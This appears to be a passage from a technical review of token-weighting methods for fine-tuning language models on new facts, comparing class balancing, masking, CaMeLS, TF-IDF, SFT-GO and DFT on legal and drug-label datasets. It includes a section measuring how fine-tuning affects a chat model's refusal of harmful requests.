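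Edit weights have also found a use in reinforcement learning. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Large Language Models via Fine-grained Reinforcement Learning with Minimum Editing Constraint*, call their method RLMEC. A separate model rewrites a wrong solution into a correct one with as few changes as possible, and the main model trains partly by imitating the rewritten solution. To find the changes, RLMEC uses the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one sequence into another. For the two versions of the Florida paragraph the distance is 2, because "1" becomes "3" and "5" becomes "0". The imitation loss then has the weights

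$$w_t = \begin{cases} \gamma & \text{if token } t \text{ is new or replaced} \\ \phi\,\gamma & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\gamma$ scales the whole imitation loss and the penalty $\phi$ reduces the weight of the copied tokens.

RLMEC beat the other training methods on average, but its token-level signals contributed little. When Chen and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model without them, accuracy fell from 79.5% to 78.8% on commonsense questions and rose from 58.2% to 58.4% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Removing the imitation loss cut the GSM8K score to 7.4%. Training on corrected solutions therefore mattered far more than emphasising the corrected tokens. However, Chen and colleagues removed the token-level rewards along with the weights, so the test does not measure the effect of the weights alone. It also concerns reasoning, where a model can't succeed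 by memorising one changed word.

### Equal shares for groups of tokens

An edit weight suited to one data set may not suit another. A weight of 6 gave Guha's edits 63% of the loss, but it would give the two digits in the Florida paragraph only 11%. Group-balanced fine-tuning avoids this by fixing each group's share of the loss and calculating the weights from those shares.

Heimann and Jacob divide the trained tokens into $K$ classes, such as fact and surrounding text. Their class-balanced loss averages the loss within each class and then averages over the classes:

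$$L_{\text{class}} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{c} \frac{1}{n_c} \sum_{t \in c} \ell_t$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of tokens in class $c$ and $\ell_t$ is the cross-entropy loss of token $t$. The span-balanced loss does the same for spans, the unbroken runs of tokens from one class. If there are $P$ spans and span $s$ has $n_s$ tokens, it is

$$L_{\text{span}} = \frac{1}{P} \sum_{s} \frac{1}{n_s} \sum_{t \in s} \ell_t$$

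A single formula covers both, along with uniform fine-tuning. It has two exponents, $\alpha$ for the classes and $\beta$ for the spans. For a token in span $s$ of class $c$, the weight is

$$\omega_t = \frac{1}{M}\, m_c^{\alpha-1}\, n_s^{\beta-1}, \qquad m_c = \sum_{s \in c} n_s^{\beta}, \qquad M = \sum_c m_c^{\alpha}$$

and the loss is $\sum_t \omega_t \ell_t$. The weights always add up to 1. With $\beta = 1$, $m_c$ is the number of tokens in the class, and with $\beta = 0$ it is the number of spans. Each class receives the share $m_c^{\alpha}/M$, so $\alpha = 1$ divides the loss in proportion to size and $\alpha = 0$ divides it equally. A negative $\alpha$ gives the smaller class the larger share.

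In the Florida example, let 60 unchanged tokens come before "30" and 38 after it. The text then has two classes and three spans:

| Setting | Fact's loss share | Weight of each digit | Weight of each unchanged token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform ($\alpha=1$, $\beta=1$) | 2% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Halfway ($\alpha=0.5$, $\beta=1$) | 12.5% | 0.0625 | 0.0089 |
| Class-balanced ($\alpha=0$, $\beta=1$) | 50% | 0.25 | 0.0051 |
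| Span-balanced ($\alpha=1$, $\beta=0$) | 33% | 0.17 | 0.0056 or 0.0088 |
| Beyond equal ($\alpha=-0.5$, $\beta=1$) | 87.5% | 0.44 | 0.0013 |

With class balancing, each digit weighs 49 times as much as an unchanged token. This is the same as using an edit weight of 49 and dividing by the total. The equivalent edit weight is about 44 for NC-Real, 112 for RealVal and 6 for OpenFDA.

These weights can make the changed tokens contribute most of the gradient. If the changed digits have a probability of 0.01 and the unchanged tokens 0.7, the digits contribute 6% of the summed gradient magnitude under uniform weights and 77% with class balancing.

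Class balancing and span balancing weight the changes differently when a text has more than one. Suppose an amendment changes the two digits and also adds an 18-token clause. Class balancing gives these 20 tokens half of the loss, and the digits get a tenth of that half, or 5% of the total. Span balancing with both exponents at 0 divides the same half equally between the two changed spans, so the digits get 25% of the total. This setting makes sense if a short change is as important as a long one.

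One of Heimann and Jacob's formulas helps to explain why the two versions usually scored about the same. For a fixed class, let $\bar\ell_s$ be the average loss in span $s$ and $\bar n$ the average span length. Then

$$\text{average over tokens} - \text{average over spans} = \frac{1}{\bar n}\,\mathrm{Cov}(n_s, \bar\ell_s)$$

Weighting each span equally gives a different average loss from weighting each token equally only if a span's length is related to how hard its tokens are. If the 60 tokens before "30" have an average loss of 0.2 and the 38 after it have an average of 0.5, the average is 0.316 over tokens and 0.35 over spans. If all the spans in a class have the same length, the two averages are equal. The citations in Housing-QA are all between 11 and 24 tokens long. With $\alpha$ at 0, the AUC on the answers was .7719 when spans were weighted equally and .7721 when tokens were.

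Reweighting also changes the reported training loss without changing the model. If the model gives each changed digit a probability of 0.01 and each unchanged token a probability of 0.98, the uniform loss is 0.11 and the class-balanced loss is 2.31. Loss curves from two training methods are therefore comparable only if both use the same average. The balanced average is more useful for a new fact because it falls visibly when the model learns the digits.

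The formula doesn't determine the classes, so the user has to choose them, and the choice affects each class's share of the loss. If the unchanged tokens of the Florida paragraph are split into a heading and a body, three classes share the loss equally and the fact's share falls from a half to a third. A user who cares about the shares may be better off setting them directly.

### Masking the surrounding words

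The extreme case is masking, which gives the surrounding tokens no weight, as ordinary fine-tuning does with the prompt. The model still receives the masked words before the fact as input, but it isn't trained to predict them.

Heimann and Jacob compared masking with balanced training on Housing-QA. Guessing among the ten citation options would score .100. The table also includes anchoring, which trains on the fact tokens alone but penalizes changes to the original model's predictions for the surrounding tokens.

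| Training on Housing-QA | Answers, Qwen (AUC) | Trained citations, Qwen | Untrained citations, Qwen | Answers, Llama (AUC) | Trained citations, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | .560 | .580 | .752 | .507 | .800 |
| Uniform | .652 | .988 | .583 | .630 | .991 |
| Class-balanced | .760 | .983 | .600 | .748 | .987 |
| Masked | .768 | .379 | .355 | .727 | .577 |
| Anchored | .746 | .581 | .739 | .752 | .681 |

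Masking matched balanced training on Qwen's answers, but it left the model much worse at recognising the citations than before training. Learning the answers changes weights that the model also uses for citations, and with masking, no part of the loss counteracts the damage. In balanced training, a third of the loss was enough to teach the citations almost perfectly.

How much this drawback matters depends on whether the model still needs to learn the surrounding words. In Housing-QA, the model should learn the citations too, so masking discards useful training. When a statute the model already knows is amended, the model only needs to retain the surrounding words. On NC-Real, a loss that gave the surrounding text almost no weight reached an overwrite rate of .970 with Qwen, compared with .950 for class balancing in the same set of runs. However, NC-Real does not test whether the model can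 still reproduce the rest of the statute, so we don't know whether this small gain came with damage to that ability.

Anchoring seems a better fit for amended laws, since it preserves the old wording while the model learns the new number. It had a higher overwrite rate than balanced training on OpenFDA with both models (.891 against .842 to .852 on Llama) and a slightly higher one on NC-Real with Qwen, but balanced training had the higher rate on NC-Real with Llama. But anchoring can't teach new wording. On Housing-QA, Qwen's score for the trained citations did not change after training.

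Many legal users need an answer and its citation together, and balancing helped much less when the models had to write both. Heimann and Jacob tested this on 150 trained items with a single seed. The models got both right in 49.3% of cases after balanced training and 48.7% after uniform training. The joint test must have accepted approximate citations, because the models wrote the exact citation less often than they got both right, in 40.7% of cases after balanced training and 36.0% after uniform training.

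### Facts fixed and facts broken

Training a model on new facts can make it get other facts wrong that it previously got right. RealVal measures this with a second set of values, 750 for Qwen and 800 for Llama, which each model ranked correctly in two separate tests before training. Any errors on this set after training are therefore new.

Class balancing fixed more mistakes than uniform training but also broke more correct values. It fixed an extra 1.73 percentage points of the mistakes for each extra point of correct values it broke, though Heimann and Jacob don't state which model this figure is for. Anchoring fixed an extra 1.24 points for each extra point it broke, and most other methods barely differed from uniform training.

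For both models, the extra emphasis on new facts broke more values than it fixed, even though the ratio was above 1, because the two percentages refer to sets of different sizes. One percent of Qwen's 750 correct values is 7.5 values, while 1.73% of its 246 mistakes is only about 4. For Llama, with 322 mistakes, the figures are 8 and about 6. The ratio would have to be about 3 for Qwen or 2.5 for Llama to break even.

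The sizes of the sets depend partly on how Heimann and Jacob selected the items. But Qwen did get more of these values right than wrong, ranking the true value first for about two thirds of all the candidates. The comparison also covers only the difference between the two methods, so training as a whole may still do more good than harm. And if a wrong answer about a new law is much worse than one about an old law, the trade-off may be worthwhile.

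### Refusing harmful requests

Chat models learn to refuse harmful requests, and fine-tuning on harmless texts can weaken this behaviour. Heimann and Jacob tested whether the weights also influence this side effect. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, on 2,000 problems from GSM8K. In each solution, a fixed marker separates the reasoning from the final answer, so the two classes of tokens are easy to tell apart. The answers make up 5.09% of the trained tokens, so giving both classes equal shares of the total weight multiplies the weight of each answer token by 9.8.

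Before and after training, the model responded to 420 harmful requests and 350 harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from another developer, judged which responses were refusals. The table gives averages over five seeds, in percent, with $\beta = 1$ throughout:

| Training | Refuses harmful requests | Refuses harmless requests | Difference | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.5 | 19.8 | 75.7 | 58.2 |
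| Uniform ($\alpha = 1$) | 81.0 | 7.3 | 73.7 | 68.4 |
| $\alpha = 0.5$ | 82.9 | 7.8 | 75.1 | 67.8 |
| Equal shares ($\alpha = 0$) | 85.7 | 10.2 | 75.5 | 67.4 |
| $\alpha = -0.5$ | 89.2 | 11.3 | 77.9 | 64.8 |

Equal shares preserved about a third of the refusals that uniform training lost, and the effect was in the same direction in all five seeds. The model was about as good at mathematics either way. With $\alpha$ at −0.5, it refused more harmful requests but lost 3.6 points of accuracy.

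The model also refused more harmless requests as $\alpha$ fell. Heimann and Jacob argue that balancing does more than make the model generally reluctant, because the difference between the two refusal rates grew. This holds only if a general increase in reluctance would raise both rates by the same number of points, which is unlikely when one rate is near 80% and the other near 7%. Signal-detection theory has a standard measure for this purpose:

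$$d' = z(\text{harmful}) - z(\text{harmless})$$

where $z$ converts each rate into a position on a normal distribution. By this measure, the untrained model scores 2.54, uniform training 2.33 and equal shares 2.34. So the benefit of equal shares looks almost entirely like a general increase in refusals. The score of 2.45 at $\alpha = -0.5$ suggests a real improvement in telling the two kinds of request apart, though a small one.

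It is also unclear why the weights have this effect. Equal shares put less weight on the reasoning steps, so the model may stay closer to its original behaviour on long passages. A lower learning rate with uniform weights might do the same, but Heimann and Jacob did not test this in their refusal experiment.

The effect of fine-tuning on refusals varies greatly between models and training sets. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct still refused 97.8% of the harmful requests after training on GSM8K, so balancing could have prevented only a small drop in refusals. After training on Alpaca, a set of general instructions and responses, it refused only 49.6%.

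### When the answer is most of the text

Class balancing, which gives each group of tokens an equal share of the loss, would be the wrong method for Alpaca because the useful answer takes up most of each response. Suppose a response has 80 answer tokens and 20 tokens of standard phrases. Uniform fine-tuning gives the answer 80% of the loss. Class balancing reduces this to 50%, so each standard-phrase token counts four times as much as an answer token. Heimann and Jacob therefore limit their claim to short, clearly marked facts in long texts.

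A legislature may also rewrite a whole section instead of changing one number. Most of the tokens are then new, so they already account for most of the loss in uniform fine-tuning. If one number in the new section is especially important, someone could assign it to a separate class, but comparing the old and new versions would not single it out because almost every word has changed.

Balancing also helps less when the model predicts the surrounding text almost perfectly. If the model gives each unchanged token a probability of 0.999, the two new digits in the Florida paragraph already supply 95% of the summed pull under uniform weights, and class balancing raises their share to 99.9%. If the model still doesn't learn the number, it probably needs more training steps or more varied examples of the new law.

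## How can the words that carry the fact be found when nobody has marked them?

Anyone who has both versions of the Florida statute can find the changed digits by comparing them. A news article about a new prime minister has no earlier version, and neither does the label of a new drug. Before a program can give the fact tokens in such texts more weight, it has to identify them.

### Learning the weights from questions

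Hu, Mitchell and colleagues attribute the poor results of uniform fine-tuning to noisy tokens. They trained a small model to choose each token's weight in the training loss, a method they call CaMeLS (Context-aware Meta-learned Loss Scaling). CaMeLS treats a token as important if training on it helps a model answer questions about the document, so the method needs a collection of documents with questions and answers.

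Each round of training involves two models. The weighting model reads a document and outputs a weight $w_t$ for every token. A proxy model, which stands in for the model that someone will later update, then takes one gradient step on the weighted loss:

$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha \, \nabla_\theta \sum_t w_t \, \ell_t(\theta)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate of this inner step. Next, the program asks the updated proxy a question $q$ about the document and computes an outer loss from the correct answer $a$:

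$$L_{\text{outer}} = -\log p_{\theta'}(a \mid q) + 0.1 \, L_{\text{loc}}$$

The term $L_{\text{loc}}$ measures how much the step has changed the proxy's predictions on unrelated web text. The program then adjusts the weighting model to lower the outer loss. Differentiating with respect to one token's weight shows what it learns:

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{outer}}}{\partial w_t} = -\alpha \; g_t \cdot \nabla L_{\text{outer}}(\theta')$$

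A token's weight should rise if its gradient $g_t$ points in the same direction as the gradient of the outer loss. In the Florida example, a gradient step on "3" makes the model more likely to answer "How many days' notice must a landlord give?" correctly, while a step on "monthly" probably does little.

In real use, a model may read thousands of documents before anyone asks it anything, so Hu and colleagues had the proxy take steps on six documents in a row, rather than a single step, before answering questions about them. They also usually let it keep its changes for the next round. The proxy and the weighting model were both versions of DistilGPT-2, which has only 82 million parameters. Once trained, the weighting model adds about 1% to the time a larger model needs per document.

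Hu and colleagues tested the method on three sets of documents with questions. StreamingQA has whole news articles, SQuAD has Wikipedia paragraphs of about 150 tokens, and ArchivalQA has New York Times paragraphs of about 80 tokens. A model trained on between 1,170 and 3,001 of these texts, then answered questions without seeing the texts again. They scored the answers with F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer. They tuned the learning rate separately for every method, so a shared rate can't explain the differences between methods.

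On StreamingQA, CaMeLS raised F1 by 0.31 for the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL and by 0.19 for GPT-Neo 1.3B. These are evidently relative increases, of 31% and 19%, because absolute scores in this setting are very low. *Online Adaptation of Language Models with a Memory of Amortized Contexts* (2024) repeated the comparison and gives the F1 scores out of 100:

| Model and weighting | StreamingQA | SQuAD | ArchivalQA |
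|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, uniform | 7.48 | 6.78 | 10.78 |
| GPT-2 XL, salient spans only | 9.42 | 6.74 | 14.11 |
| GPT-2 XL, CaMeLS | 11.67 | 10.15 | 15.74 |
| Llama 2 7B, uniform | 13.54 | 17.01 | 21.35 |
| Llama 2 7B, salient spans only | 18.97 | 18.66 | 22.75 |

CaMeLS performed best among the weighting methods on GPT-2 XL, but the model still could not answer most questions. When Hu and colleagues instead let GPT-2 XL look up documents with a standard search method, it reached an F1 of 68 on ArchivalQA with no change to its weights.

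Most tokens had learned weights close to either a high or a low value. Numbers and proper nouns most often had high weights. Rounding every weight to one of the two extremes made the results only slightly worse, so most of the benefit comes from choosing which tokens to train on.

Part of speech alone was not enough to identify the words that carry the fact. When Hu and colleagues gave each token the average weight for its part of speech, or a random weight from the same part of speech, the models improved insignificantly or not at all over uniform weights. Context also matters. In a statute, the "30" in "30 days' notice" and the "83" in a section number are both numbers, but few people would ask about the section number.

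However, CaMeLS doesn't identify what is new. The weighting model's only input is the document, so it has no information about what the larger model has already learned. In an amended statute, it might give high weights to every notice period, including the unchanged ones. This would often do little harm, because tokens the larger model predicts well produce small gradients even at a high weight.

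Hu and colleagues updated models no larger than GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. Weights learned with a proxy less than a seventieth of its size transferred to it, and weighting models trained on one set of documents usually worked on the others too. The later study could not run CaMeLS on Llama 2 7B, because training the weighting model ran out of memory on an 80-gigabyte GPU. The GPT models avoid this problem because DistilGPT-2 uses the same tokenizer and can serve as their proxy. Whether learned weights would help today's much larger models is an open question.

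### Names, dates and rare words

Simpler rules need no questions. One is to train only on salient spans, mainly names and dates. In the table above, this rule clearly beat uniform weights in four of six comparisons, tied in one and had a smaller lead in the other. It suits news, where the new fact is often a name. In a statute, the rule gives an amended period such as "30 days" no weight unless the program that finds the spans treats it as a date.

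Another common rule is TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency. It comes from search engines and gives a high score to a word that is frequent in one document but rare in others. Li, Larson and Leach (2026), in *Rebalancing Token Importance in Language Models with TF-IDF Weighted Cross-Entropy Loss*, applied it to single tokens. The weight of token $v$ in a text is proportional to

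$$\text{tf}(v) \times \left[\log\frac{1 + N_d}{1 + \text{df}(v)} + 1\right]$$

where $\text{tf}(v)$ counts how often the token occurs in the text, and $\text{df}(v)$ counts how many of the last $N_d$ texts contain it.

Suppose the last 128 texts are paragraphs from various laws. "Tenancy" is a single token that occurs five times in the Florida paragraph and in six of the 128 texts, so its TF-IDF score is 19.6. The digit that changed, "3", occurs once in the paragraph but in 120 of the texts, because laws are full of numbers, so its score is 1.06. "Tenancy" would therefore get 18 times the weight of "3".

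Li and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that a tokenizer may split a rare word into common pieces. Hu and colleagues avoided this in their TF-IDF comparison by scoring whole words and giving each token its word's score. But "30" is common even as a whole word in laws about notice periods, and a frequency-based score is the same whether the number is new or old.

Li and colleagues designed their method to stop models from memorising text word for word. In five models of 1.1 to 13 billion parameters, it shortened the longest memorised passages by 14% on average with LoRA. With full fine-tuning of the smallest model, it shortened them by 58%. Question-answering scores hardly changed, but the questions came with a passage containing the answer, so they did not test whether the model had learned new facts.

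One of the paper's examples suggests that TF-IDF training can make a model lose the facts along with the wording. A training passage says that sixty-five soldiers moved to Little Rock in November 1860. After uniform training, the model reproduced the passage exactly. After TF-IDF training, it wrote instead about the closing of the arsenal in 1917 and a force of over 100,000 men. Someone teaching a model a new law wants it to keep the facts even if the wording changes.

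### Training on the worse of two groups

Instead of fixing the weights in advance, a program can sort the tokens into two groups and emphasise whichever group the model currently predicts worse. Kim, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *SFT-GO*, minimise

$$L_{\text{GO}} = (1-\lambda)\,L + \lambda \max(L_{\text{important}},\, L_{\text{unimportant}})$$

where $L$ is the usual average loss and the other two are averages within each group.

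With the right groups, the rule starts well on the Florida paragraph. Suppose the two new digits each have a probability of 0.01 and the 98 unchanged tokens each have a probability of 0.98. The digits are the worse group, so with $\lambda$ at 0.9 their loss share is 90.2%. Once their average loss falls below that of the unchanged tokens, the rule switches to the unchanged tokens and the digits' loss share drops to 0.2%, a tenth of their share under uniform fine-tuning.

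Kim and colleagues tried several ways to group the tokens, including TF-IDF and LLMLingua-2, a model that shortens prompts by estimating which tokens to keep. With TF-IDF, the loss on the "important" tokens soon fell below the loss on the rest. They write that training then resembled standard training. By their formula, however, a large $\lambda$ would give the important tokens much less weight than standard training does.

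Their models still improved on average across a set of general benchmarks. The average score of Llama 3.1-8B, fine-tuned on about a thousand varied prompts and responses, rose from 45.1 to 47.0 with TF-IDF groups and to 47.3 with LLMLingua-2. These benchmarks mostly test reasoning, general knowledge and following instructions, so they don't measure whether a model has learned a fact from its fine-tuning texts.

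Heimann and Jacob tested SFT-GO on new facts, both with TF-IDF groups and with the known roles of the tokens. The scores below are for Qwen, with the AUC for Housing-QA and the overwrite rate for the other two sets:

| Data set | Uniform | SFT-GO, TF-IDF groups | SFT-GO, known roles | Balanced, known roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing-QA | .652 | .630 | .756 | .760 to .769 |
| NC-Real | .909 | .841 | .910 | .954 |
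| OpenFDA | .544 (with penalty) | .329 | .605 | .788 to .799 |

With TF-IDF groups, SFT-GO did worse than uniform training on all three sets. Group balancing with TF-IDF groups didn't beat uniform training either, so the poor results are largely due to the groups.

Even with the right groups, SFT-GO gained nothing on NC-Real. Its rule may stop emphasising the new values once the model predicts them about as well as the prose, whereas group balancing keeps their share fixed. This is more plausible than Heimann and Jacob's explanation that the rule emphasises the long surrounding text because it is the hardest group. Legal prose is very unlikely to be harder than the new values at the start of training, when Qwen's average loss on them is 4.99 per token. But SFT-GO's switching has an advantage on Housing-QA, where Qwen, with known roles, picked the right citation for untrained jurisdictions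 72% of the time, against 60% to 62% with balancing.

Heimann and Jacob found a similar result for a method by Ye and colleagues (2025), which also weights two groups by their current losses. When given the known roles, the method reached an overwrite rate of .905 on NC-Real, about the same as uniform training. Finding the fact tokens is therefore necessary for these methods but not sufficient.

### How good do the groups have to be?

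To measure the effect of the groups alone, Heimann and Jacob kept equal shares for all groups and changed only how they sorted the tokens. They did this on Housing-QA with Qwen, where balancing with known roles raises the AUC by up to .117 over uniform training. The table gives the part of that gain that each grouping recovered:

| How the tokens are grouped | Share of the gain |
|---|---|
| Random spans with a realistic mix of lengths | −8% |
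| The true span lengths of each text in random order | 9% |
| Bins by surprisal | About the same as random |
| Trained detector | At most a third |
| Language model as tagger | 85% |

The two random groupings test whether cutting the text into pieces of the right sizes is enough. It isn't, because a 9% gain is about .011 in AUC, which is no more than the typical variation between seeds.

Surprisal is the loss that the untuned model has on a token. Sorting tokens by surprisal might seem a sensible way to find new facts, but this experiment hardly tests the idea. Heimann and Jacob used bins with equal numbers of tokens. If $K$ bins each hold $N/K$ tokens and receive an equal share of the loss, the weight of every token is

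$$\frac{1}{K} \cdot \frac{K}{N} = \frac{1}{N}$$

which is uniform fine-tuning. Some differences could remain if the program balances each batch separately, but a large gain was never likely.

The detector is a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier. Its inputs are the surprisal of the tokens up to five places away and the entropy of the model's predictions at those positions, a measure of its uncertainty. It did better than grouping tokens at random but far worse than using their known roles. A token may be hard to predict because it belongs to an answer, an unfamiliar citation or an unusual turn of phrase, and surprisal and entropy don't distinguish these cases well.

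Heimann and Jacob used Claude Opus 5 as the tagger, asking it to mark the answer and the citation in each training text. By one measure, its labels exactly matched the true ones in 1,166 of 1,176 texts, but it also marked about one extra token for every three correct answer tokens.

The paper reports the tagger's share of the gain as 85% in the main text and 98.8% in an appendix. The main-text figure is relative to span balancing, which gained .117, so the tagger's gain is .100. The appendix figure may be relative to class balancing, which gained .108, in which case the tagger's gain would be .106. The difference between the two gains would then be smaller than the variation between seeds, and the figures would be compatible. By either figure, the tagger does nearly as well as the known roles.

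Housing-QA is an easy test for a tagger, though, because its format is so rigid that a few lines of code could mark both the answer and the citation.

### Plausible wrong values

NC-Real is harder because the tagger has to find one altered value in a real statute. A law on ending tenancies may give different notice periods for weekly, monthly and yearly tenancies, along with fees and deadlines, and the new text alone doesn't show which of these has changed. Claude Opus 5 had an error rate of 29.3%. Balanced training with its labels gave an overwrite rate of .905, slightly below that of uniform training, so the gain from balancing disappeared entirely.

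Heimann and Jacob then randomly corrupted 30% of the true labels, and the overwrite rate hardly changed. They conclude that the kind of error matters more than the number of errors, because the tagger's wrong values are plausible and so mislead the model.

The repetition of each altered statute under four headings suggests a more specific reason. If the tagger picks the wrong number in one copy, it will probably pick the same number in the other three, so the true value never receives extra weight. If errors are instead random, with an independent 30% chance in each copy, all four copies of a fact are wrong less than 1% of the time. This explanation is a conjecture, because Heimann and Jacob don't say how they distributed the random errors.

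The values that the tagger misses could account for the entire loss. Class balancing treats them as surrounding text and gives them about half their uniform weight. Suppose the model learns the 70.7% of values with correct labels at a rate of .954, as it does when all labels are true. If it learned the missed values at a rate of .787, the overall rate would fall to .905 without any further effect from the wrongly marked numbers.

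Ordinary amendments may be even harder to tag. The deliberately odd values in NC-Real should stand out, whereas 30 days is a normal notice period. On OpenFDA, the tagger preserved a large share of the gain, which Heimann and Jacob attribute to the values there, drug doses, being more distinctive. When several numbers in a text could be the new one, comparing the text with its old version is a much safer way to mark it. Without an old version, a person may have to check the labels.

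## Why do weights based on the model's own confidence often suppress the fact?

A language model gives every training token a probability, so a program can weight tokens by how well the model already predicts them. This requires no labels, questions or earlier version of the text. Many recent methods do this, and most give more weight to tokens with higher probability. That can work well when the model's predictions are right. A changed fact contradicts those predictions, so these methods may give it almost no weight.

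### Multiplying the loss by the probability

The simplest of these methods is Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), which Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) introduced in *On the Generalization of SFT*. It multiplies each token's loss by the probability $p$ that the model currently gives to that token:

$$\ell^{\text{DFT}} = -\,\mathrm{sg}(p)\,\log p$$

The symbol sg (for "stop-gradient") means the program treats this $p$ as a constant when it computes the gradient. The gradient at the logits is therefore the usual one multiplied by $p$, so the pull on the correct token changes from $1-p$ to $p(1-p)$.

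A new digit with a probability of 0.01 has a pull of 0.99 under the usual loss and 0.0099 under DFT. The pull of an unchanged token with a probability of 0.98 barely changes, from 0.02 to 0.0196. The digit therefore pulls about 50 times as hard as the unchanged token under the usual loss, but only about half as hard under DFT. In the Florida paragraph, the two digits' share of the summed pull falls from 50% to 1%.

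DFT also makes a new fact slow to learn. Suppose "3" and "1" are the only candidates, and gradient descent updates the difference between their logits directly with a constant step size. DFT then needs about 19 times as many steps as the usual loss to raise the probability of "3" from 0.01 to 0.5, and nearly 1,000 times as many if the probability starts at 0.0001. Adam would narrow this gap only if the fact had its own model parameters.

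Wu and colleagues derived the rule by comparing fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. The usual loss has the same gradient as reinforcement learning in which the model samples its own tokens and receives a reward of $1/p$ when a sample matches the training text. They argue that this reward is far too large for improbable tokens and makes training unstable. Multiplying by $p$ makes the reward a constant 1. But the model would sample such a token only with probability $p$, so on average the rare sampling cancels out the large reward. Ordinary fine-tuning computes that average directly, and its pull never exceeds 1.

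DFT works very well for mathematics, whether or not its derivation is sound. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 100,000 worked solutions and tested it on five sets of problems. Its average accuracy rose from 15.9% to 18.0% with uniform fine-tuning and to 31.6% with DFT.

### What DFT does to new facts

In the same study, uniform fine-tuning raised accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions from real users, from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT lowered it to 30.1%. Wu and colleagues conclude that DFT reinforces the model's existing predictions, and they recommend uniform fine-tuning for teaching new facts.

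Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found the same in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*. They taught Qwen3-4B facts about 200 invented authors and tested it with multiple-choice questions. Accuracy rose from 53.5% to 83.5% with uniform fine-tuning but only to 55.8% with DFT. They tuned each method's settings separately, so a badly chosen learning rate is unlikely to explain the gap.

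In Heimann and Jacob's experiments, DFT lowered Qwen's AUC on the Housing-QA answers from .560 before training to .529. The numbers in the Florida example don't explain this drop, because Heimann and Jacob chose questions on which Qwen was unsure. A correct answer with a probability near 0.5 has a DFT pull of about 0.25, the highest possible.

A likelier explanation is that each question has different answers in different states. Suppose the answer is yes in 10 states and no in 15, and the model can't yet tell the states apart. With $p$ as the probability of "Yes" and $q = 0.4$ as the share of yes-states, the average push on the logit of "Yes" is

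$$\text{usual loss: } q - p, \qquad \text{DFT: } (2q-1)\,p(1-p)$$

The usual loss stops changing $p$ when it reaches 0.4, but DFT lowers $p$ at every value, so the model moves towards answering "No" everywhere. As it does, the ten yes-states lose their weight in the loss, which removes most of the signal the model could use to learn what distinguishes them. Similarly, if a training set contains two copies of an old law for each copy of the new one, DFT drives the probability of the new value to zero instead of letting it settle at one third.

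On NC-Real, the statutes with altered values, Qwen's average log-probability for the new values fell from −4.99 per token before training to −12.56 after DFT, even though DFT trained the model on those values. DFT never directly lowers a correct token's probability, so the fall must come from training on other tokens. The usual loss corrects such a fall because a token's influence on the update grows as its probability drops. Under DFT, an improbable token's influence shrinks instead, so nothing raises its probability again.

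*PriFT* documents this loop on medical exam questions. It grouped tokens from held-out examples into five levels by their original probability and tracked them as Llama 2 7B was trained with DFT. Probabilities in the top groups soon rose almost to one, while those in the lowest groups fell towards zero.

Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning (ASFT), from Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tries to stabilise DFT with a penalty for moving away from the original model:

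$$L_{\text{ASFT}} = L_{\text{DFT}} + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{base}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

The KL divergence measures how far the new model's predictions $\pi_\theta$ are from the original ones, $\pi_{\text{base}}$. On new facts, the KL penalty limits how far the fact's probability falls but doesn't teach the fact. In OpenFDA, the drug labels with invented doses, the new doses had an average log-probability of −2.81 in the untuned Qwen model, −11.22 after DFT, −4.78 after ASFT and −1.09 after uniform training. On Housing-QA, ASFT's AUC was .509, lower than DFT's.

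These results seem to clash with those of Zhu and colleagues, but the tests measured different things. Zhu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on 10,000 medical exam questions. The average score on three medical tests rose from 31.4% to 33.4% with uniform fine-tuning and to 42.0% with ASFT. Those tests used questions that weren't in the training set, so they mostly measured how well the model applied medical knowledge it already had, while the Housing-QA score measures whether a model learned the particular answers in its training set. The *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026) also describes using ASFT to fine-tune a 744-billion-parameter model for tool use.

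### Choosing tokens with a reference model

Other methods compare the model with a fixed reference. *PriFT* takes its weights from the model before fine-tuning, which breaks the self-reinforcing loop. PriFT-prob multiplies each token's loss by its original probability. If "3" started at 0.01, its weight stays at 0.01 for the whole run. That weight is very small, but it keeps the training signal for "3" from vanishing when the token's current probability falls.

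PriFT-mass either keeps or drops each token entirely. It adds the correct token's original probability to those of all tokens that were no more likely, and trains on the correct token only if the sum is at least 0.5. This is meant to keep tokens that are hard to predict but still rank high among the alternatives. However, if the old digit "1" had a probability of 0.95, the sum for "3" is at most 0.05, so the model never trains on it. For a yes-or-no question, the rule keeps roughly the answers the model already preferred.

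Rho-1, from Lin and colleagues (2024), favours tokens on which the current model has a much higher loss than a reference model trained on selected data. This can filter out noise that neither model can predict. But if the reference model hasn't learned the new law either, it also has a high loss on "3", so the rule treats the new digit as noise.

*Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes EKSFT, a method that drops the tokens where the model is most uncertain (those with the highest entropy) and those whose predictions have moved furthest from the reference model's. The entropy test usually keeps a changed digit, because the model is sure of the old one. The KL test is more likely to drop it as soon as learning begins. Suppose training has lowered the probability of the old digit, "1", from 0.95 to 0.5 and raised that of the new digit, "3", from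 0.01 to 0.46. The KL divergence at that position is then 1.44, twelve times that of an unchanged token whose probability has risen from 0.7 to 0.9. EKSFT would probably drop the digit at this point. It also adds a penalty that pulls the predictions for dropped tokens back towards the reference model's.

Heimann and Jacob tested all of these on Housing-QA:

| Training | Answers, Qwen (AUC) | Answers, Llama (AUC) | Trained citations, Qwen |
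|---|---|---|---|
| None | .560 | .507 | .580 |
| Uniform | .652 | .630 | .988 |
| DFT | .529 | .515 | .483 |
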